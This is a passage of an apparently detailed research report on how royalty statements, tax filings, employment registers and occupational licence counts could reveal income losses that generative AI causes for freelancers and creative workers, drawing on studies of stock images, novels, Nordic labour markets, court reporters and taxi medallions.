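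Part of the jump in 2025 comes from a change in who reports. Schlinger explains that CISAC for the first time included The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects streaming royalties for songwriters in the United States, and that the collective accounted for about 52 percent of the growth. Without it, collections would have grown by about 5.4 percent.

Growth has slowed from 7.6 to 6.6 to 5.4 percent. AI is one of several possible reasons. The 2023 figure included a strong recovery in concerts after the pandemic, and income from television and radio fell by about 3 percent in 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports* cites a forecast by Futuresource Consulting that digital music revenue would grow more slowly, by about 7 percent a year from 2025 to 2028, because services are shifting from winning subscribers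 to earning more from each one.

The forecast for 2028 may still come true. The predicted loss of €4 billion is a quarter of €16 billion, so if it refers to the same total as the accounts, it implies collections of about €12 billion in 2028, a fall of more than a fifth in three years. The accounts to 2025 show no sign of such a fall, though the losses could come late in the forecast period. CISAC represents creators who want AI companies to pay them, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

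A streaming service's accounts would not reveal dilution by AI music, even if it were severe. If the service pays out a fixed share of its subscription revenue, the total is the same whether people listen to human or AI music, and only its division changes. The record industry's figures have the same limitation. *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan* (Beach, 2026) reports that global recorded music revenue grew by 6.4 percent in 2025, but that revenue could keep growing while a particular group of musicians lost most of its income.

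The totals also take very different amounts of time to appear. US recorded music revenue rose by 6.9 percent in the first half of 2026 (Connelly 2026, *RIAA Reports $6 Billion In Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue*), and the RIAA published that figure on 1 September, two months after the period ended. Money that a society collected in January 2025 first appeared in CISAC's worldwide total in November 2026, 22 months later.

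Some national societies report sooner, usually in the middle of the following year. Burnod (2026) reported in *LaScam : une année 2025 dynamique* that the French society LaScam collected €128 million in 2025, 2.6 percent more than the year before. Pacilio (2026) reported in *Direitos autorais batem recorde no Brasil* that the Brazilian music society UBC paid out more than 1 billion reais for the first time, mainly because of streaming.

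Payouts to creators can rise while collections fall. Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026) reports that SACD, a French society for playwrights, screenwriters and directors, paid its members a record amount in 2025, although a decline in audiovisual income reduced its collections. Societies generally pay out money some time after they collect it, so a fall in collections is an earlier sign of lost income than a fall in payouts.

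### Stock images after AI images arrived

Stock image sites give the clearest evidence that AI has cut the sales on which creators earn royalties. In December 2022, the site that Goldberg and Lam studied announced that it would accept AI-generated images if artists labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still banned AI images from editorial content, which shows real brands or illustrates news, because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks and Chanel, for which artists could not sell AI images.

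They used difference-in-differences on monthly counts for each search term. From the seventh month after the announcement, sales of images made without AI were about 32 percent lower in the ordinary markets than the comparison predicted. The number of artists uploading such images was 22 percent lower. Total sales, including AI images, rose by almost half. (Goldberg and Lam give 39 percent, which reads their logarithmic estimate directly as a percentage.)

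Prices are uniform and the artist's percentage is fixed, so a fall in sales should reduce royalties by a similar proportion. However, the 32 percent fall in sales includes artists who left. Average sales per remaining artist fell by roughly 12 percent. Some of those who left may have switched to making AI images and may now earn more.

The site's total payout would have been misleading, as it was on freelance marketplaces. It would have shown growth throughout because makers of AI images earned royalties too. A useful indicator has to separate payouts by how artists made the images. This site can do that because it requires labels and suspends accounts that break the rule.

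Goldberg and Lam had no data on royalty payments. They recorded whether each new image had ever sold, so their estimate leaves out repeat sales and sales from the older catalogue, including the illustrator's 400 existing drawings. Some buyers may also have switched from ordinary to editorial images, which would raise sales in the comparison group and make the loss look larger than it was.

In the first six months after the announcement, before the policy took effect, the number of artists uploading images without AI fell by about 16 percent, and their sales fell by 13 percent. AI images on the site can hardly have caused this, but artists may have expected the competition and stopped uploading. A site that tracked active contributors would have noticed the decline half a year before the new images arrived, though an artist who stops uploading has not necessarily lost income yet.

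Company accounts are less informative than such counts because an agency's income can rise while its contributors' income falls. *The Silent Collapse*, by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, reports that in 2024 Getty Images' revenue from creative stock fell by 4.5 percent although the company as a whole grew. Shutterstock's revenue rose by 7 percent to $935.3 million, but $104 million of that came from licensing content to AI companies. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, explains that such fees go to the rights holders, who are not necessarily the authors. Shutterstock set up a fund to pay artists whose work trained its AI tools, but these payments could hide a loss of ordinary royalties unless royalty statements list them separately.

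### Self-published novels

A comparable study of books used sales data instead of a ban. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, sampled 14,419 self-published genre novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through an AI detector and matched each book to daily sales from a panel kept by a major publisher. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the titles and earned 11.3 percent of the revenue.

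The paper reports that about 19 times as many of these books sold copies in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but their combined revenue was only about nine times as high. Much of this would be expected without AI. The sample contains almost no books published before 2023, so even a steady flow of new titles would have made the catalogue 13 times as large after 13 quarters. Older books also sell less, which lowers average revenue per title.

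A better comparison uses the same sales period for every book: any pre-orders plus the first 90 days after release. On this measure, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. The exception was the fantasy, supernatural and horror genre, where AI books appeared last and were least common. There, revenue per book with no detected AI text rose by 35 percent.

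Dilution would produce this pattern, but Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational. The authors who wrote without AI in 2025 were not all the same people as in 2023. If some of the better-selling ones had started using AI, their books would have moved to another group, lowering the average for the rest even if nobody had lost a reader. Following the same authors over time would settle this.

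Revenue per book rose for 2024 releases before falling for 2025 releases, so someone who checked the figures in early 2025 would have seen no decline.

The study calculates revenue as units times price, before Amazon's commission, so it does not show what authors received. It also leaves out payments from the Kindle Unlimited fund, although dilution should be most direct there because the books share one pool. The paper does find that books without AI text had a smaller lead in genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles. Amazon announces the size of the fund each month but also sets it, so it could add money to keep the rate per page steady while AI books took a growing share.

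Less is known about authors who work with publishers. Publishers keep royalty statements private, and most figures on authors' incomes come from surveys by writers' organizations, whose members may be more likely to answer if they have lost work. Translators often receive a flat fee instead of a royalty. Their losses would show up in commissions, as they did in Upwork translation contracts, and might never appear in royalty records.

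### What a test would need

No published study appears to have tested whether royalty data shows displacement earlier than other sources. The stock image and book studies show that sales fell, but both appeared long after the event. Goldberg and Lam published the stock image study in May 2025, 29 months after the site announced its policy.

Data from the stock site allow a rough check on the idea that commissions fall before royalties. Image freelancers on Upwork lost work after image generators appeared in mid-2022, but the stock site's sales of ordinary and editorial images followed similar trends until the December announcement. If generators had already taken many of the site's customers, sales of ordinary images should have fallen relative to editorial ones. This is weak evidence, because the generators were still poor in 2022 and the two studies measure different things.

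A proper test for income losses from AI would start with statements that list income by type of work. A collecting society could compare income from background music, which AI can imitate easily, with income from songs that people play because they like the singer. Both groups would need to be on the same services and under the same payment rules, so that a new fraud filter or eligibility threshold affected them equally.

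The test would also need payments dated by the month of use rather than the month of payment, because a society that paid for nine months of radio plays at once would otherwise create a jump in the data. Researchers should also separate new releases from the catalogue. The 90-day window that Chakrabarty and colleagues used for novels would work for songs and images too. With monthly reports, the first figures for works released in January could be ready by about June.

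Outsiders cannot detect income losses from payout records without the platforms' help. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that measuring AI content on a music service requires both a detector and a representative sample of the catalogue, and that cooperation may not be in the platform's interest. Payment data is even more sensitive than catalogue data. Even a cooperative service would have records of only part of a musician's income. A songwriter may receive money from a collecting society, a publisher and two distributors, and may not add it all up until she files her tax return.

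## Tax filings

For many freelancers, the annual tax return is the only record that shows all their income together. In the United States, it is also one of the last records of that income that anyone receives. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives several partial records earlier, on dates set well in advance.

### A client lost in March 2026

Suppose a freelance copywriter earned $5,000 a month throughout 2025. A software company paid her $3,000 of this by bank transfer, and $2,000 came through an online marketplace. At the start of March 2026 the software company switches to ChatGPT and stops ordering from her. These are the records that could show her loss:

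| Record | Due at the IRS | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated tax payment for January to March | 15 April 2026 | Perhaps a smaller payment |
| Estimated tax payment for April and May | 15 June 2026 | Perhaps a much smaller payment |
| Form 1099-NEC from the software company | 1 February 2027 | $6,000, after $36,000 for 2025 |
| Form 1099-K from the marketplace | 31 March 2027 | Probably no form at all |
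| Annual return | 15 April 2027, or 15 October with an extension | $30,000 of freelance income, after $60,000 |
| Published IRS statistics for 2026 | (published around the end of 2028) | An average for a large group |

Nobody withholds tax from freelancers' fees, so they send the IRS estimated payments four times a year. Suppose a freelancer's income falls 60 percent at the start of March 2026. Her income is then 20 percent lower than a year earlier for January to March and 60 percent lower for April and May. If she recalculated each payment, the June one would show the loss clearly, three and a half months after it happened. But she can avoid a penalty by paying a quarter of last year's tax each time, and then her payments don't change. She gets the excess back as a refund in 2027.

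The payment also includes no record of what she earned or who paid her. The Treasury publishes a daily total of the tax that individuals pay directly, but that total includes tax on investment gains. A good year on the stock market can raise the total by far more than lost freelance work lowers it.

Businesses use Form 1099-NEC to report fees they paid to people who are not employees. Marketplaces and payment apps use Form 1099-K. Both forms report annual totals, so $6,000 from the software company could be two months at $3,000 or twelve months at $500. The marketplace probably won't file a form for the copywriter, because she is unlikely to have had more than 200 transactions, which is required even though her $24,000 is above the dollar limit. Beech estimates that tax data take one to two years to be ready for research, and tax secrecy limits who can use them.

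### One person's whole income

The wait can be worthwhile because a tax return combines income that other records hold separately. Suppose the copywriter takes a part-time job in a shop in May 2026 that pays $2,000 a month:

| Income | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Wages | $0 | $16,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $46,000 |

Her income has fallen 23 percent, but the marketplace's records show no change, the shop's payroll shows a new hire, and the household survey counts her as employed all year. The software company's accounts show that it stopped paying her, but not whether she found other work.

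The same records help avoid false alarms. If she had dropped the software company because an advertising agency offered her a staff job at $75,000, her freelance income would also have collapsed. A tracker based on payments to freelancers would count her as displaced, while her tax return would show that her income had risen.

Tax returns are not much help in identifying a freelancer's occupation. Freelancers report their profit on Schedule C and choose a code for their type of business. One code covers all independent artists, writers and performers, so a copywriter, an illustrator and an actor can share it. Form 1040 also has a space for an occupation next to the signature, but filers can describe their work however they choose.

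The new occupation codes on 1099 forms will not help much. Tab Service, which prepares these forms for businesses, reports that Forms 1099-NEC and 1099-MISC now have space for the codes. The codes exist for a tax break on tips, so they identify hairdressers and waiters but not copywriters.

### A boom in self-employment that surveys did not find

The share of US workers who reported a profit from self-employment on their tax returns rose by about 20 percent after 2000 and peaked at just under 12 percent in 2014, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research. Labor surveys showed no such rise, but this difference does not by itself show that the surveys were missing growth in gig work.

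Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, compared tax returns with the forms that firms file. The rise in self-employment after 2005 came mainly from earnings that people reported themselves, and mainly from people who could gain from the Earned Income Tax Credit. It did not match any change in the payments firms reported making to gig and other contract workers.

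The earned income tax credit is a subsidy for low earners that at first grows as they earn more. For a parent of two whose credit is still growing, another $1,000 of reported self-employment income adds $400 to the credit and costs about $141 in self-employment tax, a net gain of $259. The parent therefore has a reason to report babysitting income previously left out, or even to invent some.

Garin and colleagues isolated the effect of tax incentives on reporting by comparing people whose incentives differed only because of an event at the end of the year. A baby born on 31 December, for example, can entitle the parents to a larger credit for the whole year, while a baby born a day later cannot. Parents can't work more in a year that has already ended, so any difference in reported self-employment between the groups must come from reporting. The study found that tax incentives increased reported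 self-employment.

The 2022 version of *New gig work or changes in reporting?* attributed up to 59 percent of the growth in self-employment, and all of its tendency to rise in bad times, to changes in reporting. If AI pushed office workers into low-paid jobs, some would start to qualify for the earned income tax credit and would report small amounts of income that they had always earned. Tax data would then suggest that they had turned to freelance work, and would understate how much they had lost.

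### New thresholds for the 1099 forms

The forms that firms file look like the safer source because they did not show this false boom, but Congress has since changed which payments firms must report on them. Cole (2025) explains in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Changes 1099 Thresholds* that the law raised the threshold for Forms 1099-NEC and 1099-MISC from $600 to $2,000 for payments made from 2026 on. The threshold will rise with inflation from 2027, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

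The threshold for Form 1099-K has changed more often. In 2021 Congress lowered it from $20,000 and 200 transactions to $600, but the IRS kept delaying the change. Avalara (2024), a tax software company, lists the thresholds for 2023 and 2024. The IRS then planned a $2,500 threshold for 2025, according to the law firm Littler. The 2025 law instead restored the original limits, which the IRS (2025) confirmed apply retroactively.

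| Tax year | 1099-NEC from a client | 1099-K from a marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 | Over $20,000 and over 200 transactions |
| 2024 | $600 | Over $5,000 |
| 2025 | $600 | Over $20,000 and over 200 transactions |
| 2026 | $2,000 | Over $20,000 and over 200 transactions |

If a translator earned a steady $12,000 a year from 40 marketplace contracts, the marketplace would have had to file a form for her for 2024, but not for 2023 or 2025. A series based on these forms would show her marketplace income rising from nothing to $12,000 and then disappearing. The 2025 drop would look like displacement, which would be easy to believe because translators on Upwork were losing contracts that year.

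The false drop would also vary by state. PayPal's *Current Form 1099-K Reporting Thresholds 2025 Update* says the company follows lower state thresholds where they exist. Researchers comparing states with heavy and light AI use could mistake this variation for an effect of AI.

The change to Form 1099-NEC affects the smallest jobs. If six clients each pay a copywriter $1,500 a year, their forms add up to $9,000 for 2025 and nothing for 2026. Small jobs with no commitment are also the ones clients can most easily give to AI, so the new rule removes from the filings many of the payments a tracker would most need, starting in the same year as the loss in the example.

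Researchers can make the years comparable by applying the $2,000 threshold to the older forms, but this introduces a different error. If a client cuts its spending on the copywriter from $2,400 to $1,800, the second payment falls below the threshold, and the data show a $2,400 loss instead of a $600 one.

Income can also disappear from tax forms when the method of payment changes. A client who pays by card or through a payment app doesn't file Form 1099-NEC, because the company that processes the payment is responsible for any reporting. If a client who used to pay $30,000 a year by bank transfer starts paying the same amount in 12 installments through an app, there may be no form from either company.

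### Late returns, unreported income and incorporation

Freelancers must report all their business income whether or not anyone sends them a form, as Tab Service points out, so the thresholds do not change what they owe. In practice, people report much less of their income when nobody else reports it. The IRS has estimated that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of their wages, but more than half of the income for which there is little or no reporting by others.

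Underreporting does not distort measured percentage changes in income as long as freelancers declare a constant share. If a freelancer always declares 80 percent of her income and then loses half of it, her declared income also falls by half. But the share could change for 2026, because many small payments will no longer generate a form. Some freelancers may stop declaring them, which would look like lost work.

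The returns that arrive by the end of April contain too few freelancers. People who expect a refund tend to file early, while self-employed people, who more often owe money and have complicated accounts, are more likely to use the extension to October. Analysts could compare the April returns with those that arrived by the same date a year earlier, but losing income may itself change when people file. For example, a copywriter who overpaid her estimated tax because her income fell has a reason to file quickly.

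Freelancers can also change the legal form of their business. Suppose the illustrator sets up a company taxed as an S corporation, a common arrangement for small firms. Her clients generally no longer need to file Form 1099-NEC, and she stops filing Schedule C. Her $60,000 might now appear as $35,000 in wages from her company and $25,000 as a share of its profits. She would move from the count of self-employed illustrators to the count of employees, although her work and total income had not changed. Researchers can avoid this mistake by adding up each person's income from all sources, which requires access to individual records.

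### Faster tax records in Europe

Several European countries collect tax data much sooner. British employers have had to report wages to the tax authority on or before each payday since a nationwide rollout began in 2013. Official statisticians use these reports to publish a first estimate of the number of employees and their median pay around the middle of the following month. The reports do not include employees' occupations.

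Since 6 April 2026, British sole traders and landlords with more than £50,000 a year in gross income have also had to send the tax authority quarterly totals of their income and expenses. The threshold is set to fall to £30,000 in April 2027 and £20,000 in April 2028. If a British copywriter lost a client in March 2026, her first update, for 6 April to 5 July, was due on 7 August, about eight months before a US freelancer's annual return would be due.

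The early updates will be hard to interpret. There are no quarterly figures for 2025, so the first year-on-year comparison will not be possible until August 2027. The first group consists of people whose income was above £50,000 in the 2024–25 tax year. Some of them usually earn £40,000 but had one unusually good year. Their income will probably fall back whether or not AI affects their work, which could lower the group's average.

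An EU directive known as DAC7 requires online platforms to report by 31 January each year what they paid each seller in the previous year. Unlike the US forms, these reports divide the payments by quarter, and they have no minimum for services such as writing or design. If a French copywriter lost her marketplace clients in March 2026, the reports due in January 2027 would show that her income fell between the first and second quarters.

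In the Nordic countries, monthly reports from employers cover nearly all employees and include detailed occupations, which US wage reports to the states mostly lack. Finland's Incomes Register, which the tax authority maintains, also records pensions and benefits, so a researcher can see within months that someone's wages have stopped and unemployment benefits have begun. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026), published in January, used data up to September 2025, a lag of about four months.

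*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) describes a public website that already uses Norway's records to compare private-sector employment each month in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Between October 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.3 percent in the least exposed. The site's headline index is the difference, −0.2 percentage points.

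The Norwegian data platform withholds any count below five, and the researchers treat a missing count as zero. If the number of young translators in a month fell from five to four, the data would show a loss of five. Hernæs and Kostøl found similar patterns in individual records, so this does not seem to affect the main results. However, the Norwegian register leaves out the self-employed and the Finnish one mostly covers wages and benefits, so neither would show the copywriter's loss.

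### Three neighbors, different results

Researchers in Finland, Norway and Sweden have repeated the US payroll comparison with these registers. The results differ:

| Study | Data until | Young workers in the most exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Finland (Kauhanen and Rouvinen) | September 2025 | No decline relative to less exposed jobs |
| Norway (Hernæs and Kostøl) | February 2026 | No clear decline, but an imprecise estimate |
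| Sweden (Lodefalk and colleagues) | First half of 2025 | Down 5.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs |

In Norway, young software developers and a few other exposed groups fell behind, but the decline disappeared when Hernæs and Kostøl ranked all occupations by exposure. This suggests that studies of a few selected occupations can exaggerate the problem. Facius and Iacono's *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* also found no robust evidence of displacement in Norway up to March 2025.

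*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) compared occupations within the same Swedish employers. In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 percent. The average effect on the young since ChatGPT's release was only about 1 percent, and gaps of similar size had appeared before the release. Those earlier gaps were moving in favor of young workers in exposed jobs, so they do not explain the later decline.

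The Swedish register covers employees, so a young programmer who leaves a job to freelance counts as a loss. Lodefalk and colleagues assume this affects exposed and unexposed occupations equally. That seems doubtful, since programmers can switch to freelancing more easily than nurses can.

The Finnish study used the same within-employer method and found that young people's employment in exposed jobs had, if anything, risen. The Swedish and Finnish studies score AI exposure differently, which may partly explain why their results differ, but neither had data on which employers used AI.

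### Asking Danish workers whether they use AI

In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, software developers and office clerks, to answer a survey about AI chatbots. About 25,000 people gave complete answers each time. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked the survey answers to a monthly register of earnings, hours and occupations that the tax authorities compile.

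The study used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations before and after November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but the gap was as large before ChatGPT existed. Users' earnings and hours did not change afterward relative to non-users, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result also held for daily users. In the survey, 97.7 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

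The researchers then compared workplaces. About 43 percent encouraged chatbot use, and their total hours did not change relative to the others. Young workers' share of jobs in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points across the country, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even if each of these workplaces had suffered the largest decline that the estimates allow, 0.33 points, they would have lowered the national share by only

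$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14$$

points, less than a quarter of the fall.

The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used records up to June 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. The study's one major update, in March 2026, extends the records to December 2024 and finds that chatbot users were slightly more likely to have switched occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

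The study could still have missed displacement. It surveyed people who worked in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so a firm that had already dismissed all its copywriters could not enter the sample through them. Comparing users with non-users also misses any loss that affects both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such losses were small, because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in the economy.

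### Small firms that adopted AI early

A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), reaches a less reassuring conclusion. This working paper from Denmark's central bank uses the government's survey of technology in firms. The EU dropped the questions on AI from its common survey in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so the researchers could identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and follow their employment in the monthly register.

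Firms that had adopted AI fell further below their growth trends, estimated from 2021 and 2022, than comparable firms without AI. The gap was about 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. It came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time employees, where it reached about 15 percent. These firms hired less instead of dismissing more people. Employment at AI adopters was about 25 percent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent below in others, and wages did not change.

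A firm can fall 11 percent below trend while still growing. If its staff grew by 8 percent a year before 2023 and by 4 percent a year for the next three years, it would be almost 11 percent below trend but have 12 percent more staff. The trends are also based on the two years of recovery from the pandemic, which may be a poor guide to later growth. Comparing adopters with non-adopters corrects for this only if the recovery faded equally in both groups. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since the same strategy might lead a firm both to adopt AI and to hire less.

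The estimate of the gap has also fallen, from about 8 percent over two years in *Prompting Change*, slides from June 2026 (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), to 6 percent in the September paper.

The central bank found no clear effect on total employment in Denmark. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, thinks the people these firms did not hire have found jobs elsewhere. Researchers could use the registers to test this by following new graduates from year to year and comparing their pay.

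The two Danish studies reach different results for the same period. By the end of 2024, the early adopters in Bonin and colleagues' study were roughly 6 percent below trend, while Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a 2 percent change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. One likely reason is that the studies used different comparison groups. About 41 percent of workers whose employers had no AI policy, tools or training had still used chatbots at work, so Humlum and Vestergaard partly compared chatbot users with other chatbot users. Bonin and colleagues compared early adopters with firms that reported no AI, and most of their effect comes from small firms.

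The second result depended on the monthly register. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the firms' annual accounts, the uncertainty range was about −8 to +5 percent, too wide to tell a 6 percent shortfall from no effect. The shortfall had been growing in the register since 2023, but the first Danish study of these records, in May 2025, reported almost no effect. The central bank published its estimate in September 2026, more than a year after the US payroll study.

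## Occupational licences and copyright registers

US tax records rarely identify a freelancer's occupation, but for some occupations a government office already keeps a list of names. A California court reporter, a paid tax preparer and a real estate agent all need a licence or registration number before they can charge for their work. The lists do not record earnings, so a court reporter with one booking a month looks the same as one with twenty. The registers can show only how many people enter and leave the occupation.

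### How slowly a register shrinks

Take a state with 12,000 licence holders in some occupation. Each licence lasts two years and renewal dates fall evenly across that time, so 500 licences come up for renewal every month. Then AI takes so much of the work that a tenth of the holders, 1,200 people, quit at once. They don't write to the licensing board to resign. They let their licences lapse, 50 a month, and the register shrinks each month by

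$$\frac{10\%}{24} \approx 0.4\%$$

If 10 percent of licence holders quit at once and renewals are spread evenly over two years, the register is 2.5 percent smaller after six months, which a few extra retirements could also explain. The full 10 percent takes two years to appear, or longer if some of the quitters keep renewing in case the work comes back. That is a cheap precaution for a court reporter in California, where renewal costs $225.

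Newcomers can react much faster. If 100 people a month normally apply for a first licence and 40 of them decide not to, first applications fall by 40 percent in the first month. Entries for the licensing exam can drop just as quickly, unless training takes years. In that case, students who have nearly finished will probably still sit the exam, and school enrollment would fall first.

### Court reporters in California

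Court reporters produce the word-for-word record of hearings and depositions. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists them among the seven occupations most exposed to AI, but notes that exposure is not the same as displacement. According to a California State Assembly review, about 4,752 people held an active California licence in December 2023, over 19 percent fewer than at the legislature's previous review of the licensing board.

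That looks like a warning about AI, but the exam figures point to an older cause. Candidates must pass a dictation exam, an English exam and a professional practice exam. These totals come from the meeting papers of the Court Reporters Board (2026):

| Year | Dictation entries | First attempts at dictation | Dictation passes | First attempts at English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 339 | 48 | 28 | 51 |
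| 2021 | 175 | 41 | 36 | 41 |
| 2024 | 350 | 181 | 162 | 202 |
| 2025 | 308 | 156 | 165 | 368 |

(The English figures run from March to the following February.)

If a reporter's career lasts 35 years, an occupation of 4,752 people needs about 136 newcomers a year to stay the same size. Only 28 candidates passed dictation in 2018 and 36 in 2021, so the register was already bound to shrink before ChatGPT's release. Total entries did not reveal the shortage because most candidates were retaking the exam. Entries were almost the same in 2018 and 2024, although nearly four times as many people took the exam for the first time in 2024.

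A rule change would have caused a false alarm in the 2025 figures. In January 2025 California began to accept a national association's test for *voice writers*, who repeat what people say into a mask or covered microphone instead of typing it on a steno machine. Those candidates can skip the state's dictation exam. First attempts at dictation fell by 14 percent in a year, which could have looked like newcomers giving up on an occupation exposed to AI, while first attempts at the English exam rose by 82 percent. By October 2025, 144 of the state's 332 licensed voice writers had qualified through the national test. A bill before the state Senate in August 2026 would extend the exemption to steno reporters with a national certificate, which would probably lower dictation entries again.

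Renewal payments do not suggest that licensees are leaving in large numbers either. The board expected these payments to bring in $1.294 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year, about 2 percent more than the year before, and it has not raised the fee since 2018.

California law also protects these jobs by barring courts from recording certain proceedings electronically, so even perfect speech recognition could not replace reporters in those proceedings. The board has been following a state Supreme Court case on whether the ban is constitutional when no court reporter is available and a litigant cannot afford to hire one. If the ban were lifted, demand for reporters could drop quickly, but the register would take a long time to reflect the drop.

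### Tax preparers, real estate agents and sworn translators

Anyone who prepares federal tax returns for pay must have a preparer tax identification number and, as GAO notes, use it on the returns. The IRS (2025) put the number of paid preparers at more than 800,000 in October 2025. The IRS's *Return Preparer Office Federal Tax Return Preparer Statistics* (2013) gives 638,317 on 1 February 2013. Preparers renew every year and some register only after the filing season has begun, so a February count misses people whom an October count includes, and the two figures do not show growth of a quarter.

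Annual renewal also makes the register change in steps. If a tenth of preparers lost their clients to AI software in March, the number of valid registrations would not fall until the following January. A preparer with five clients needs the same registration as one with 500, so a gradual loss of clients would not appear in the register at all.

Real estate agents are usually paid on commission, but an agent who sells nothing stays on the register until her licence expires, which can take up to four years in California. The number of first-time applications would respond sooner to a fall in agents' incomes, but it also depends on the housing market. If mortgage rates rose and fewer houses were sold, fewer people would apply even if AI had no effect.

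In many European countries, courts or ministries authorize *sworn translators* to certify translations of documents such as birth certificates. A sworn translator who earns €20,000 a year from certified documents and €30,000 from product catalogues would lose 60 percent of her income if her catalogue clients switched to machine translation. She would still need the authorization for her remaining work, so the register of sworn translators would not change.

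None of these counts includes people's reasons for leaving, so a falling count could not by itself tie their departure to AI.

### Taxi medallions and ride-hailing

A taxi *medallion* is a licence, in the form of a metal plate on the hood, that gives one vehicle the right to pick up passengers who hail it in the street. Unlike a court reporter's licence, a medallion can be sold, so its price gives economists a market estimate of what the right to earn is worth.

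Counting licences would not have revealed the taxis' losses. Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* reports that New York had 13,587 medallions in 2015 and Chicago capped its number at 6,904, and that taxis still needed them however many passengers they lost. Counting drivers would have been misleading, because their number rose. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) found in tax records that the number of self-employed taxi, limousine and ride-hailing drivers in the United States more than tripled between 2013 and 2016, as people signed up to drive for Uber and its rivals.

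Medallion sales and prices did react, in this order:

| | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Uber arrives | May 2011 | 2011 |
| Number of medallions sold | Too few sales in many months to judge | 507 in 2012, 361 in 2013, 89 in 2014 |
| Taxi revenue peaks | 2013 | No figures before 2013 |
| Prices peak | 2013 to 2014 | 2013 |
| Prices fall steeply | From late 2014 | 2015 and 2016 |
| Price at the end of 2016 | About half the peak | About 80 percent below the peak |

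In Chicago, sales of taxi medallions collapsed before prices did. In September 2013 the city offered 50 new medallions for at least $360,000 each and found no buyers. The median price in 2014 was still about $325,000, but that figure excludes owners who could not find a buyer. *Regulatory Distortion* (Anil and Ellison, 2017) reports that sales often dropped before prices in several cities.

In theory the price should move before income. A buyer pays for the profits she expects, so if a medallion earns $50,000 a year after costs and buyers want a 5 percent return, it is worth

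$$\frac{\$50{,}000}{0.05} = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

If buyers expect profits to halve three years from now, the price drops at once to about $568,000, even though the owner's income has not changed yet.

New York's buyers did not see that far ahead. Prices kept rising for at least two years after Uber arrived and fell steeply only after taxi revenue had peaked. The New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission's *Fare and Lease Cap Report* (April 2013) treated rising prices as a sign of a "healthy and robust" industry. Professional investors also misjudged Uber. Bagchi mentions a well-known commentator who valued the company at $5.9 billion in June 2014, two years before investors valued it at $66 billion.

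The official price figures were also unreliable. In November 2014 the *New York Times* reported that New York taxi medallions had lost 17 percent of their value. The city's published figures had shown flat prices, and the city withdrew them, according to VI Consortium, which reprinted the article. A commission spokesperson called the newspaper's findings "speculative" and "misleading", according to WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014).

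A price can also fall for reasons unrelated to competition. If buyers in the example wanted a 6 percent return instead of 5, the medallion would be worth $833,000, also a drop of 17 percent, even though no one's income had changed. Bagchi estimates that a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in loan rates was associated with a fall of roughly $200,000 in New York medallion prices.

Debt may explain even more of the crash. Rosenthal (2019) investigated medallion loans for the *New York Times*, and the blogger Donnelly quotes the findings. Buyers at the peak typically earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to lenders, and nearly everyone interviewed in the industry expected a collapse even without ride-hailing. A 10 percent fall in income would have left such a buyer with nothing after loan payments. Lending on those terms made prices very sensitive to any loss of fares, so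 ride-hailing and debt probably both contributed.

### What happened to the drivers

Abraham and colleagues followed people who had already been driving in 2009 and 2010. Four years after Uber arrived in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, drivers who had earned less than $12,000 a year were 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year than they would otherwise have been. Those who had earned more mostly stayed, but their annual earnings from driving were about $1,200, or almost 7 percent, lower. Both groups seem to have driven more miles, which may have limited the loss.

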